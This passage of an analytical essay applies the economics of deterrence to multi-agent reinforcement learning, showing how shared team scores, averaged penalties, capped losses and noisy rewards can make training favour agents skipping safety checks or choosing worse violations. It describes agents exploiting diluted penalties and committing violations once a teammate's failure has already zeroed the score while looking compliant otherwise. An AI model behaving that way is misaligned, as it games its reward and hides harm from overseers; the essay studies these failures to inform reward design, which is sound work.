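# Shared team rewards and weakened individual penalties in multi-agent training

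## Penalties that rise with harm, and rewards shared by a team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training several AI systems together when the outcome depends on what all of them do. Each system, or agent, acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Designers often compute one score for the whole group and train every agent on it. Older practices outside computing are similar in that firms pay bonuses on the results of a whole department, and courts sometimes hold every member of a group liable for damage that one member did. In all these arrangements, a penalty for one member's harmful act reaches that member through a shared result, which may weaken the penalty. The economics of law enforcement first developed the ideas needed to judge whether the penalty still deters the member from harm, and from the worse of two harmful acts.

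### Deterrence and marginal deterrence

Economists treat a penalty as a price. Someone considering a harmful act compares the gain, g, with the expected penalty, pf, where p is the probability of having to pay and f is the size of the fine. The penalty deters the act if pf is greater than g. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974), the economist George Stigler gave the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which is an expected penalty of $100. Jeremy Bentham had already calculated in *The Rationale of Punishment* that if a crime brings in £10 and the chance of punishment is one in two, the punishment has to be worth £20 just to equal the profit. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the general formula in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary. The best fine for an act that does harm h is h/p, because a person who faces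 it will go ahead only when the gain exceeds the harm.

A penalty deters only to the extent that committing the act raises the expected penalty. Polinsky and Shavell show how both kinds of court error reduce this difference. Suppose that, among the people whom the authorities catch, a guilty person escapes the fine with probability ε_A and an innocent one pays it with probability ε_C. The deterrent is then (1 − ε_A − ε_C)pf, where p is the probability of being caught and f is the fine. If the guilty escape 20% of the time and the innocent pay 30% of the time, half of the nominal deterrent pf is left. A fine that someone would have to pay whether or not they committed the act has no deterrent effect, however large it is. The same applies to teams, whose members are penalized for what other members do.

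So far the choice has been between one harmful act and none, but people often choose among several. The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria observed in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes of unequal harm carry equal punishment, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever it brings more advantage. Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) turned this observation into rules for legislators. The punishment should outweigh the profit of the offence; where two offences compete, the punishment for the greater should be large enough to make the offender prefer the lesser; and each additional part of the harm should add to the punishment. Bentham gives two examples in *The Rationale of Punishment*. If stealing ten shillings carries the same penalty as stealing five, the penalty does nothing to deter a thief from taking the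 second five. If theft with murder carries the same penalty as theft alone, burglars have a motive for murder, because killing the householder makes the theft easier and removes a witness.

Stigler restated this in the language of prices: "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." Write L for the less harmful act and H for the more harmful one. Someone who is going to offend either way picks L if

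p_H f_H − p_L f_L > g_H − g_L.

The left-hand side is the marginal deterrence, the extra expected penalty for choosing the more harmful act over the less harmful one. It has to exceed the extra gain. The condition doesn't require either penalty to be large, and a schedule of severe penalties can still fail it.

### When graduated penalties are worth having

An argument that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 poses a problem for graduated penalties. If an authority doubles a fine and halves the probability of detection, the expected fine stays the same and enforcement costs less. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning sets every fine at its maximum, so a worse offence carries the same fine as a lesser one.

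Shavell (1992), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, showed when the need for marginal deterrence defeats Becker's argument. If one general level of effort fixes the chance of catching every kind of offender, as with a patrol that notices whatever happens on its street, only the size of the sanction can distinguish one act from another. Sanctions may then need to rise more with harm than they would if each person had just one offence to consider. If the authority can aim its effort at particular acts, the optimal sanctions are equal and marginal deterrence has to come from detection. As Bond and Hagerty (2009) explain in *Preventing crime waves*, the authority can attach the maximal penalty to every act and watch for the worse ones more closely. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, likewise found that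 his model, in its most general form, does not imply greater sanctions for more harmful acts. Marginal deterrence therefore depends on the expected penalty, which can rise with harm even when nominal fines do not, or fail to rise when they do.

But penalties have a ceiling, so a schedule that rises steeply has to start low, and Polinsky and Shavell note that the sanctions for lesser acts may then be too low to deter them at all. In Mookherjee and Png's model (*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, 1994), people choose how much of a harmful activity to engage in and differ in how much they gain from it. The authority monitors all levels of the activity at the same rate but can punish them differently. Mookherjee and Png conclude that, for the less harmful acts, each additional unit of harm should raise the expected penalty by less than the cost of that harm, and that the authority should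 legalise some range of very minor acts. For the more harmful acts, the answer depends on how monitoring costs compare with the costs of prosecution and punishment.

In *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017) tested whether real penalties follow this logic and whether offenders respond to it, in what they describe as the first empirical assessment. They took 7,963 inmates from a 2004 survey of US prisons, with arrests between 1953 and 2003, and matched each crime to one of the 43 offence levels in the federal sentencing guidelines. They then estimated how fast sentences lengthen in each state as offences become more serious. On average, each additional level was associated with a 2.1% longer sentence, and sentences increased with offence level in all but two states.

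Retribution would also make sentences rise with harm, so Crinò and colleagues tested other predictions they drew from Mookherjee and Png's model. Sentences were 20–30% longer where a death penalty law was in force. The gap was close to zero for minor offences and widest for the gravest, which fits a steeper schedule better than general harshness. A 10% rise in police wages, their measure of the cost of monitoring, was associated with sentences 3–6% shorter. In the half of the states with steeper schedules, a one-standard-deviation increase in the slope was associated with an average offence level 8.6% lower, but they found no significant relationship in the other half.

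Only that last result bears on behaviour, and it is the weakest of the set. The sample consists of people whom no penalty deterred, it excludes everyone serving a life or death sentence, and the slopes come from the same inmates as the offence levels. The study is better evidence that states grade their penalties than that offenders respond to the grading.

### Learning from one team score

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes the offender's place. It acts according to a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every available action in each situation. A reward is a number that the training procedure computes after the agent acts, and training adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward.

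The policy gradient is one common way to make the adjustment. The agent samples an action from its policy and receives a reward R, and the procedure makes that action more or less likely in proportion to R − b, where the baseline b is a reference value such as the average reward in similar situations. With a baseline of 10, an action followed by a reward of 7 becomes less likely, and one followed by a reward of 12 becomes more likely. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the updates, provided that b does not depend on the action, and a well-chosen baseline makes individual updates less erratic. The procedure does not check whether the action was harmful, so a harmful action followed by a reward of 12 also becomes more likely.

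A designer training several agents together can give them a team reward, which is one score computed from what all the agents did and used to train each of them. Often this is the only measurement available. For example, when five agents write a program together, the program passes its tests or fails them, and no test isolates the third agent's work. Individual rewards can also misdirect effort. A simulated footballer rewarded only for its own goals has a reason never to pass the ball. If each agent trains on the team reward alone, anything that raises one agent's expected score also raises the team's.

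Shared rewards make credit assignment difficult, which is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's result. If a team of five agents scores 7 against a baseline of 10, all five receive the same negative signal, even though four of them may have done nothing wrong. Difference rewards try to solve this by comparing the team's score with the score it would have had if one agent had acted differently. Economists call a related problem free-riding, where a member who receives only part of what its effort produces may leave the effort to teammates.

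### The harm ordering

The requirement that marginal deterrence places on a penal code has a counterpart for a trained agent. Take an agent i with two possible acts, a and a′, of which a does less harm: h(a) < h(a′). Let S_i be everything that enters the agent's score, including its portion of the team reward, any penalty, and any private gain, meaning a reward or a saved cost that goes to the acting agent alone. The harm ordering holds if, for every such pair of acts,

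E[S_i | a, π₋ᵢ] > E[S_i | a′, π₋ᵢ].

Here π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the other agents, which are the same on both sides of the inequality, and E is an average over their actions and over chance. Separating expected gains from expected penalties gives the earlier inequality, in which moving from a to a′ must add more to the agent's expected penalty than to its expected gain. Ordinary deterrence is the special case in which a does no harm.

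The ordering is easy to break, as an invented example shows. An agent can run all its safety checks, skip one, or skip all of them. Skipping one saves effort worth 2 points to the agent, skipping all of them saves effort worth 5, and skipping is always detected.

| Act | Private gain | Score with a flat penalty of 4 | Score with penalties of 3 and 8 | Score with those penalties halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
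| Runs all checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips one | 2 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Skips all | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 |

The flat penalty deters the small offence but makes the large one the agent's best choice. With penalties of 3 and 8, less harmful acts score higher. Halving both penalties reverses the order of the three acts. Stigler warned that doubling or halving an otherwise appropriate schedule of penalties distorts the deterrence of small crimes, but in this example halving leaves neither offence deterred.

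The harm ordering is stricter than anything the economists recommend. A fine of h/p is meant to permit acts whose gain exceeds their harm, and Mookherjee and Png would let some minor acts go unpunished. The disagreement depends on whether the offender's gain counts as a good. Becker counted it, but Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. The answer is less clear for AI agents, because a cost the agent avoids may be a real saving for whoever runs the system. Taken literally, the ordering would also rank doing nothing above useful work that carries a slight risk. It is most plausible when either of two offences would serve the offender's purpose, which is the case Bentham had in mind.

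Keeping the other agents' policies the same on both sides matters because one agent's expected penalty can depend on what the others do. In Bond and Hagerty's model, an authority can investigate only one of two people, and it picks the one who looks worse on imperfect information. Suppose the maximum penalty is 10, a severe offence is worth 7 to either person, and the authority picks a lone offender nine times in ten. If only one person offends, the expected penalty is 9, which is enough to deter the offence. If both offend, each has an even chance of being investigated, so the expected penalty drops to 5, less than the offence is worth. The ordering can therefore hold for one set of teammates and fail for another under the same written penalties, so a designer has to check it against each way the teammates might behave.

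### Two senses of deterrence

The literature from Beccaria to Crinò concerns people who know roughly what the consequences of an act will be and choose accordingly. Bentham answered the objection that passion does not calculate by saying that "all men calculate", some less exactly than others. A language model whose instructions explain how its bonus depends on the team's result is in a similar position. It can take a penalty into account without having incurred it before and without any change to its parameters.

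Training can deter an agent that doesn't know a penalty exists. When the agent tries an act and gets a low score, the update makes that act less likely next time.

The same inequality is relevant to calculating agents and to policy-gradient learners, because a calculating agent picks the act with the highest expected score, and policy-gradient updates push, on average, towards acts that score above the learner's current average. The two can still behave differently. With penalties of 3 and 8 in the example above, a calculating agent runs all its checks from the start. A learner that begins by choosing among the three acts at random averages about −1.3, so skipping one check, at −1, is better than its average. In the simplest version of the method, the learner therefore skips one check more often at first, and does so less often only after it has learned to run all the checks more often. A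 learner also has only a finite number of scores to learn from, and variation caused by its teammates can hide a penalty of the right average size. An agent that has read the rule does not have to discover it, though it may miscalculate or disbelieve the rule.

These two kinds of evidence are therefore poor substitutes for each other. An experiment that puts a payment rule in a model's prompt measures how the model chooses when it knows the rule, but doesn't show what training on that rule would produce. A result about gradients doesn't show how a model would act if it were told the rule.

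## When sharing a score weakens an agent's penalty

In the example of the skipped safety checks, halving both penalties made the worst act the agent's best choice. The same thing can happen in a team without any change to the written penalties, because the agent that commits a violation may receive only part of the penalty. How much it receives depends on the sharing rule, the formula that turns the team's result into each agent's score.

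Under full broadcast, every agent receives the whole team score, so a violation that lowers the team score by 20 points also lowers each agent's score by 20. Under an equal split, each of n agents receives 1/n of the team score, so the same violation lowers each agent's score by 20/n. The private share is the fraction of a change in the team score that reaches the agent who caused it, which is 1 under full broadcast and 1/n under an equal split.

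The gain from a violation may pass through a sharing rule too. Let s be the fraction of the penalty that the agent pays and t the fraction of the gain that it keeps. If an act a brings a gain g(a) and a certain penalty f(a), the part of the agent's score that depends on its own act is t·g(a) − s·f(a). For a less harmful act L and a more harmful act H, the harm ordering then requires

s(f_H − f_L) > t(g_H − g_L).

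What matters is the size of s relative to t. If both gain and penalty reach the agent whole, s and t equal 1 and the condition is the one that applies to a single agent. If the team divides both by n, the factor 1/n appears on both sides and cancels. But if the gain stays private while the team splits the penalty, t is 1 and s is 1/n, and the ordering holds only while

n < (f_H − f_L)/(g_H − g_L).

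Any schedule of penalties, however steep, fails this test in a large enough team if the more harmful act brings the larger gain.

### One example under three sharing rules

Suppose a minor violation has a private gain of 2 and a penalty of 5, a major violation has a private gain of 4 and a penalty of 20, and complying scores 0. An agent working alone scores −3 for the minor violation and −16 for the major one, so the harm ordering holds by a wide margin.

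If n agents split the penalty while the violator keeps its gain, the minor violation scores 2 − 5/n, which is positive with three or more agents. The major violation scores 4 − 20/n, which is positive with six or more. With eight or more, the major violation scores higher than the minor one.

| Agents | Penalty split, gain private: minor | Penalty split, gain private: major | Best act under this rule | Penalty broadcast, gain private: minor, major | Penalty and gain both split: minor, major |
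|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −16 | Comply | −3, −16 | −3, −16 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −2.67 | Minor violation | −3, −16 | −1, −5.33 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.67 | Minor violation | −3, −16 | −0.5, −2.67 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2 | Major violation | −3, −16 | −0.3, −1.6 |

In a team of six, the agent does better by committing either violation than by complying, but it still prefers the minor one. The penalties no longer deter violations altogether, but they still provide marginal deterrence by making the major violation less attractive than the minor one. In a team of ten, the agent prefers the major violation. The written penalties still differ by 15 points, but the violator bears only 1.5 points of that difference and gains 2 points more from the major violation before penalties.

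Full broadcast preserves the violator's full penalty at every team size by subtracting that penalty from every agent's score. In a team of ten, a major violation takes 20 points from each agent, or 200 in total, for harm that the designer valued at 20. A firm dividing a fixed sum of money cannot do this, which is the restriction behind Bengt Holmström's theorem on teams, but a training procedure can subtract any number of points. The extra penalties do not change the innocent agents' incentives on average. A teammate's violation lowers an agent's score by the same amount whatever that agent does, so the ranking of its own actions stays the same, although the unpredictable losses make it harder for the agent to learn the effect of those actions.

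Splitting the gain along with the penalty also preserves the order, but the differences shrink. For a team of ten, the minor violation is only 0.3 points worse than complying. This does no harm if the training method rescales scores to a standard size, as many do, because rescaling cancels the common factor of 1/n. But anything the designer leaves out of the pool can still change the order. A saving of 0.4 points that goes to the violator alone would matter little to a single agent facing a loss of 3, but in the team of ten it is enough to make the minor violation score better than complying.

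### Sums and averages in actual team scores

Whether a penalty shrinks with team size can depend on a detail of the formula. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams of identical language-model agents that work at the same time and send each other messages when they choose to. Every agent receives the whole team reward,

R = S(1 − λT/(NL)).

Under full broadcast, every agent receives the same team score, S − λT/(NL), where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, T is the number of tokens (units of text) the team generates, N is the number of agents, L is each agent's token allowance, and λ is 0.25. The token penalty is averaged over the team, so each agent's effect on it shrinks as the team grows. An agent that uses its whole allowance, rather than none of it, lowers the score by 0.0625 in a team of four and by about 0.016 in a team of sixteen,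 while a correct answer adds 1 in both.

Jha and colleagues deliberately chose the average so that a team of any size receives the same penalty for spending half its allowance. That is reasonable for tokens but would not be for harm. Suppose a designer subtracts 20 points times the fraction of agents that commit a major violation, and each violation gains the team 4 points. Even though every agent receives the full team score, one agent's violation changes that score by 4 − 20/n. This matches the split-penalty columns of the table, although no agent receives a private gain.

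Summing penalties across agents avoids this weakening. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as a whole organisation, with a chief executive agent that can hire up to eight specialists. They sum every agent's rewards over the whole task and train every token the agents generated on the same advantage, the amount by which a score exceeds its baseline. The rewards include penalties of 0.1 per token for turns with a malformed tool call and 0.05 per token for steps whose tool call raises an error. Because the formula is a sum, one agent's error lowers the organisation's score by the same amount whether the organisation has two members or nine. This is useful because the number of permitted hires varies from task to task during training, and an averaged penalty would have varied with it.

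Equal splits can also encourage useful work that earns no reward of its own. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn separately but add up their rewards and divide the total by n. In one test game, agents earn a point for each apple they pick from an orchard, and nothing for cleaning a nearby river, which lets more apples grow. Sharing the points gives some agents a reason to clean, and in teams of four, two agents specialised in it. Because the whole reward is pooled, dividing by n doesn't change how acts rank. Radke and colleagues also prove that, under this rule, an agent's reward carries less information about what the agents did as the team grows. This is a problem of noise, and it would remain even if better acts always had higher expected scores.

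A penalty that is hard to detect is easily confused with one that has become smaller. A survey by Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes "credit diffusion", in which uniform credit "distributes the terminal reward equally" over the agents or decisions, so that the signal for each becomes hard to detect. Yet the training methods Zhang has in mind broadcast the same undivided advantage to every decision. The signal for one decision may well be hard to pick out of the team's result, but the expected penalty for it is no smaller. Raising the nominal penalty in proportion to team size would therefore correct for a dilution that those methods do not have.

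### Where private gains come from

Agents often train on other rewards besides the team score, so checking the team-score formula for averages is not always enough. Zhang sorts the rewards in published methods for language-model teams into eight families. A reward can depend on the team's outcome, on a single agent's outcome, or on how well an agent performs a role such as planner or critic. It can also depend on intermediate steps, on tool calls, on the verdict of a debate or a verifier, or on how a coordinating agent divides up the work. The eighth family consists of weighted mixtures of the others.

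Zhang assigns a reward family to 51 works, of which 15 use a mixture and 10 use a shared team reward. Zhang picked the works by hand and warns against reading the counts as proportions of the field. Still, the larger and more practical systems in the collection mostly use mixtures, and the designers tuned the weights by hand in every mixture Zhang reviewed.

Hand-tuned weights are particularly risky when the penalty is split. In the running example, multiplying both penalties by 1.5 makes complying the best act in a team of three, where the minor violation scores −0.5 and the major one −6. With the same weight in a team of ten, the minor violation scores 1.25 and the major one 1. A designer who tuned the weight on small teams and then ran larger ones would not see the problem in the formula, because the formula would be unchanged.

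Some private parts of an agent's reward are for local tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method in which one model plays every member of a team and earns separate rewards for sharing information, for requesting it, and for its private answer. The first two rewards are applied to the part of the message that earned them. Separate rewards assign credit much more precisely than a single team score, and they also make an agent's gain private. If an agent in such a team could improve its own answer by opening a file it had no permission to read, the improvement would be credited to that agent's answer, however the penalty was shared.

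An agent can also earn private rewards through its role. *ExRole* (2026) adds weighted bonuses to an agent's per-turn reward when it gives a correct answer, supplies supporting or new evidence, or makes a well-grounded verification decision. Rewarding an agent for finding new evidence gives it a reason to do so even in ways that lower its teammates' rewards.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, which, according to Zhang, earns bonuses for running work in parallel and for getting its sub-agents to finish. Such bonuses can lead an orchestrator to start sub-agents that do nothing useful if they stay in place. Moonshot reduces the weights on both to zero over the course of training. This removes the private gain on the right-hand side of the inequality, so it can't outweigh even a small share of a penalty. The case is otherwise a poor test of sharing, because Moonshot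 freezes the sub-agents and trains only the orchestrator, which therefore has no learning teammate to share a score with.

An agent can also gain by skipping an action that is penalized. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) penalizes an agent individually for making a query but rewards the team. *JADE* (2026), a method for agents that plan and retrieve documents together, instead applies the penalty for computation to the whole team, along with the reward for the outcome, and penalizes only the responsible agent for output in the wrong format. This is better for the harm ordering because an agent that skips a retrieval shares the gain with its teammates but bears the penalty for its format errors alone.

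Even when a team shares the penalty for using tokens, an agent can still gain privately by saving them. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, each agent has an allowance of 8,192 tokens for its work, so tokens spent checking a teammate's claim are not available for its own task. If the agent also earns a local reward for that task, skipping the check brings it a private gain. This gain doesn't appear in the reward formula, so a designer who looks only for explicit bonuses will miss it.

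### Once the team has lost its score

Giving every agent the full team score (full broadcast) preserves the penalty for a mistake only if the mistake can still lower that score. Many scores can't fall again after the first failure. For example, a second bug in a program that already fails its tests adds no penalty.

Take a team of twenty that loses 20 points if anyone commits any violation, with the loss broadcast to all. A violation costs its author 20 only if none of the 19 teammates has caused the loss anyway. If each of them does so independently with probability q, the expected penalty is

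20(1 − q)¹⁹.

With q at 0.05, the factor (0.95)¹⁹ is about 0.38, so about 38% of the nominal penalty remains, or 7.5 points. With the private gains of the running example, the minor violation scores about −5.5 and the major one about −3.5. Complying is still best, but the major violation scores higher than the minor one because both carry the same penalty. This is the defect Beccaria described, and it would exist even with a single agent.

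Once q passes about 8%, the expected penalty falls below the gain of 4, so an agent scores better by committing the major violation than by complying. Each agent that learns to commit it lowers the expected penalty for the others. As a result, there are two outcomes that no agent gains by leaving on its own. One is that everyone complies, since a lone violator would gain 4 points and lose 20. The other is that everyone commits the major violation, since an agent that stopped would give up 4 points without reducing its penalty. Training may well begin nearer the second outcome, because untrained agents try many actions. If each teammate violates the rule 30% of the time early on, the expected penalty for another violation is about 0.02 points.

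Comparing several attempts at the same task, as Jha and colleagues and Zarov and colleagues both do, doesn't help when every attempt has incurred the same penalty. The penalty cancels out of the comparison, so no update can reduce it.

These calculations assume that an agent chooses without knowing what its teammates have done, but agents that read one another's messages may know. For such an agent, the average of 38% is misleading. When q is 0.05, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of 19 teammates triggers the loss, and an agent that learns of this before acting can commit the major violation without further penalty. It can comply in all other cases and so appear well deterred whenever the team's record is clean. The harm ordering therefore has to hold after a teammate's violation as well as on average.

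A cap on total penalties produces a more gradual version of the problem. Suppose the team can lose at most 20 points, and the penalties of 5 and 20 count in full until the total reaches the cap. Let r be the number of points the team can still lose. When r is at least 20, both penalties apply in full. When r is below 7, the major violation scores higher than the minor one, because its penalty is less than 2 points larger. The major violation beats complying when r is below 4, and the minor one does so when r is below 2. After three minor violations by teammates, r is 5, and an agent that was going to commit some violation would do best to commit the major one. After a fourth, neither violation adds any penalty. An equal split reverses this order, so the minor violation is the first to beat complying, and the preference for the minor violation over the major one is the last to disappear.

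The token charge of Jha and colleagues has the same structure, in a harmless setting. The factor S multiplies the whole expression, so a team that fails loses no points for the tokens it used. They intended this, because charging failing teams for tokens would have rewarded them for giving up early. It also guarantees that any success scores above any failure. If a harm penalty replaced the token charge, an agent that expected its team to fail would expect no penalty for harm. A team with a 35% chance of success would face, on average, about 35% of the written penalty, assuming that the violation did not itself change that chance.

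In all these cases, the agent's act causes further harm, but the score cannot fall any lower. Overdetermined harm, which would have happened even without the agent's act, is a separate problem.

### Whether copies of one network can free-ride

Developers often fill a team with copies of a single model. Because the copies share parameters, an update that makes one more likely to commit a violation makes all of them more likely to, and together they incur the whole penalty. This may seem to prevent the copies from exploiting one another, but whether training accounts for the combined penalty depends on the return it credits to each copy's action.

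*Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (2025) gives the policy gradient for n agents that share a policy. If each copy makes one decision, it reduces to

E[Σᵢ ∇ln π(aᵢ) · (Gᵢ − b)].

The term ∇ln π(aᵢ) is the change in the shared parameters that makes copy i's action more likely, Gᵢ is the return credited to that action, and b is the baseline. Given the parameters, the copies choose independently, so a quantity that does not depend on aᵢ contributes nothing to copy i's term on average, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average update.

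Suppose first that the procedure credits each copy with its own divided reward, its private gain minus one nth of the team's total penalty:

Gᵢ = g(aᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ f(aⱼ).

Of the n penalties in that sum, only f(aᵢ) depends on copy i's action. The others drop out, and copy i's average contribution to the update is

∇E[g(a) − f(a)/n].

Adding the contributions of n identical copies multiplies this gradient by n but doesn't change its direction. The shared network therefore learns to maximise g − f/n, as a separate agent would under a split penalty.

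Now credit each action with the sum of all the copies' returns. The n portions of the penalty add up to the whole, so the summed return is

Σₖ Gₖ = Σₖ g(aₖ) − Σⱼ f(aⱼ).

Again only the terms with copy i's own action survive, and its contribution is

∇E[g(a) − f(a)].

The penalty is no longer diluted. The two results differ by the part of f(aᵢ) that falls on the other n − 1 copies, which the first method leaves out of the credit for aᵢ. Broadcasting the whole penalty to every copy while keeping each copy's gain private also gives the second result.

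With ten copies and the first method, training favours the major violation, which scores 2 against 0 for complying. Once all ten copies commit it, the total penalty is 200 points, so each copy loses 20, gains 4 and ends up with −16. The copies do move together, as the objection says they must, but to a result that is worse for all of them than complying. The objection is stronger for a calculating agent, because a copy that reads the scoring rule and assumes the other nine will choose as it does will work out the −16 and comply.

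Comparing teammates would weaken the penalty more than dividing it does. If the baseline is the average return of the copies in the same team, every copy has received the same share of the penalty, and subtracting the average removes it completely. Only differences in private gain remain, and the major violation has the largest gain. Jha and colleagues avoid such comparisons by treating the whole team as the unit and comparing eight independent attempts at each problem.

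Jha and colleagues tested the objection directly. In one task, each of four copies of a small model holds a private number, and the team succeeds if any copy submits the complete list in order. They trained one version on the team reward and another on an individual reward, which each copy earned only when its own list was correct. In both versions, all four copies shared one network. The team solved 93% of new problems after training on the team reward and 13% after training on the individual reward. Under the individual reward, more and more copies waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. A copy's own number was useful only to its teammates, and the copy earned no reward for helping them.

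This is strong evidence that a shared network does not by itself prevent free-riding. It is less direct evidence about penalties, because the copies withheld help but did no active harm. It is also an extreme case of dilution, since each copy's own reward included none of the benefit to its teammates. Jha and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model only once per condition.

In their second task, where copies search a branching maze for an exit, the individual reward worked about as well as the team reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any copy can find the exit alone and that teammates' reports help it do so. This explains why a copy would read messages, but it is less clear why it would keep sending them when only the copy that reaches the exit is rewarded. Earlier training may have mattered, since the maze-searching copies had first trained on demonstrations of agents that reported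 their findings and the number-sharing copies had not.

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer weaker support from a much larger population. They placed 900 agents on a grid, all sharing one network. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and learned from its own average payoff. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more. Weng and Lee attribute this mainly to the network's failure to distinguish cooperative from uncooperative situations, not to the payoffs, so their result does not confirm the algebra. But cooperation held up better when they divided the agents among ten separate networks, which counts against the idea that sharing a network is a safeguard.

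## How teammates' noise hides a penalty from the learner

Full broadcast keeps the whole penalty in each agent's expected score, but an agent trains on a limited number of actual scores, which also depend on what its teammates did. Suppose a violation lowers the team score by 1 point while the teammates' behaviour typically moves it up or down by 10. A violation will then often receive a higher score than compliance, so training may end before the agent has learned which act has the higher expected score.

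### How many trials a penalty needs

Suppose each of n agents adds independent random variation with variance s² to the team score, for a total variance of ns². One agent tries two acts, m times each, and the acts differ by d in their effect on the team score. The average score for each act then has variance ns²/m, and the difference between the two averages has variance 2ns²/m. The square root of that last quantity is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If d is to be at least two standard errors, then

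d ≥ 2√(2ns²/m), which gives m ≥ 8ns²/d².

When s and d are both 1, a team of five needs 40 trials of each act and a team of 100 needs 800. Even then, the two averages are in the wrong order about 2% of the time. If only the agent's own variation affected its score, 8 trials of each act would be enough in a team of any size. Splitting the whole score equally doesn't change the number of trials needed, because it divides the noise and the penalty by the same number.

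Because the formula contains d², halving the difference between two acts' scores quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart. Suppose that in the team of 100, complying scores 0, a minor violation −2 and a major violation −3. The agent needs about 89 trials of each act to tell the major violation from complying, 200 to tell the minor one from complying, and 800 to tell the violations apart. If training stops after 300 trials of each, the agent has probably learned to avoid both violations but may not have learned which is worse. Whenever two penalties are closer to each other than to zero, learning which violation is worse takes more trials than learning to avoid both. A ceiling on penalties makes this more likely because it brings the heaviest ones closer together. It doesn't happen with the scores of −3 and −16 used earlier, where the hardest comparison is between complying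 and the minor violation.

A team score that records only success or failure has a variance of at most 0.25, however many agents there are, so the learner needs at most 2/d² trials of each act to detect a violation that lowers the chance of success by d. A drop of five percentage points can still take up to 800 trials of each act to detect.

Assuming independent noise often understates the variance. If the contributions of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is ns²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). In a team of 100, a correlation of 0.1 raises the count from 800 to 8,720. Copies of one network are likely to have correlated results because they tend to find the same problems hard. Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes the variation due to the problem's difficulty, but not the variation due to what the teammates happened to do on each attempt.

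An agent also has to try an act in order to learn about it. If it commits the violation with probability p in each episode, the number of episodes it needs is

T = 4ns²/(d²p(1 − p)).

In the team of 100, with s and d equal to 1, an agent that commits the violation half the time needs 1,600 episodes, while one that commits it 1% of the time needs about 40,400. A rare violation does little damage during training, but the agent may keep committing it at about the same rate afterward.

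The factor p(1 − p) is as small when p is 99% as when it is 1%, so an agent that almost always violates the rule learns equally slowly that complying is better. Noise doesn't favour harm on average, but a policy-gradient learner updates after every batch of scores, even when the evidence is weak, so a run of lucky scores can make a violation common. The agent then rarely complies, which gives it few chances to learn that complying is better.

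### The origin of the scaling result

In 2005, Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that learning from one global reward can require a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of agents. Their proof uses a simple problem in which each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one earning a local reward of 1 and the other 0. The learner has to find the right action for every agent, but after each trial it receives only the average of the n local rewards.

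That average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and a learner can reach at most that many different conclusions. If chance decides which actions are right, any one conclusion is very unlikely to be right for nearly all the agents, and the probability falls exponentially as n grows. To come within a small margin of the best possible result, the learner therefore needs at least

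m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4))/log(n + 1)

trials. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, Bagnell and Ng suggest that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. The formula itself guarantees only about 2,800, and for a team of 100 it guarantees only 7.

The limit is low because it applies to every algorithm, including much cleverer ones than those in use. The rewards in the proof contain no randomness. A learner that recorded every agent's action and knew that the agents' rewards are added together could find all the right actions from about n + 1 well-chosen trials by solving linear equations. An agent that ignores its teammates' actions and averages its own scores needs about 2n trials of each action while the others choose at random, or 200 of each in a team of 100. Much of what looks like noise to one agent therefore comes from not using information about its teammates.

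Bagnell and Ng also showed that if the learner receives each local reward separately, the number of trials need only grow with log n. Each trial then provides a separate measurement for every agent, and the logarithm comes from requiring all n estimates to be accurate at once. They assume that the learner knows which agents affect one another, that each agent interacts with a limited number of others, and that the learner tries every local combination of situations and actions often enough.

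In a demonstration with 400 agents, the right action earned a reward 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. A learner that used the local rewards needed far fewer trials to perform well than one that estimated the local rewards from the global reward. A policy-gradient learner that used the global reward did significantly worse than either, and policy gradients are the usual way of training language-model teams. In another test, on a simulated network of computers that fail and need rebooting, a policy-gradient learner that used only local rewards learned much faster than one that used the global reward. But Bagnell and Ng warn that the local-reward learner is not guaranteed to reach the best result for the whole team. For harm, the equivalent of a local reward is an individual penalty. It would have to cover damage to the rest of the system, which would require tracing that damage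 to one agent.

### Variance in policy gradients

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, derived a similar result for the updates themselves. They compared an agent that learns from the joint result of everyone's actions with one whose score estimates already average over what its teammates might do. Both receive the same update on average, but the first agent's updates vary more. Kuba and colleagues proved that the extra variance is at most

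(n − 1)(εB)²/(1 − γ²).

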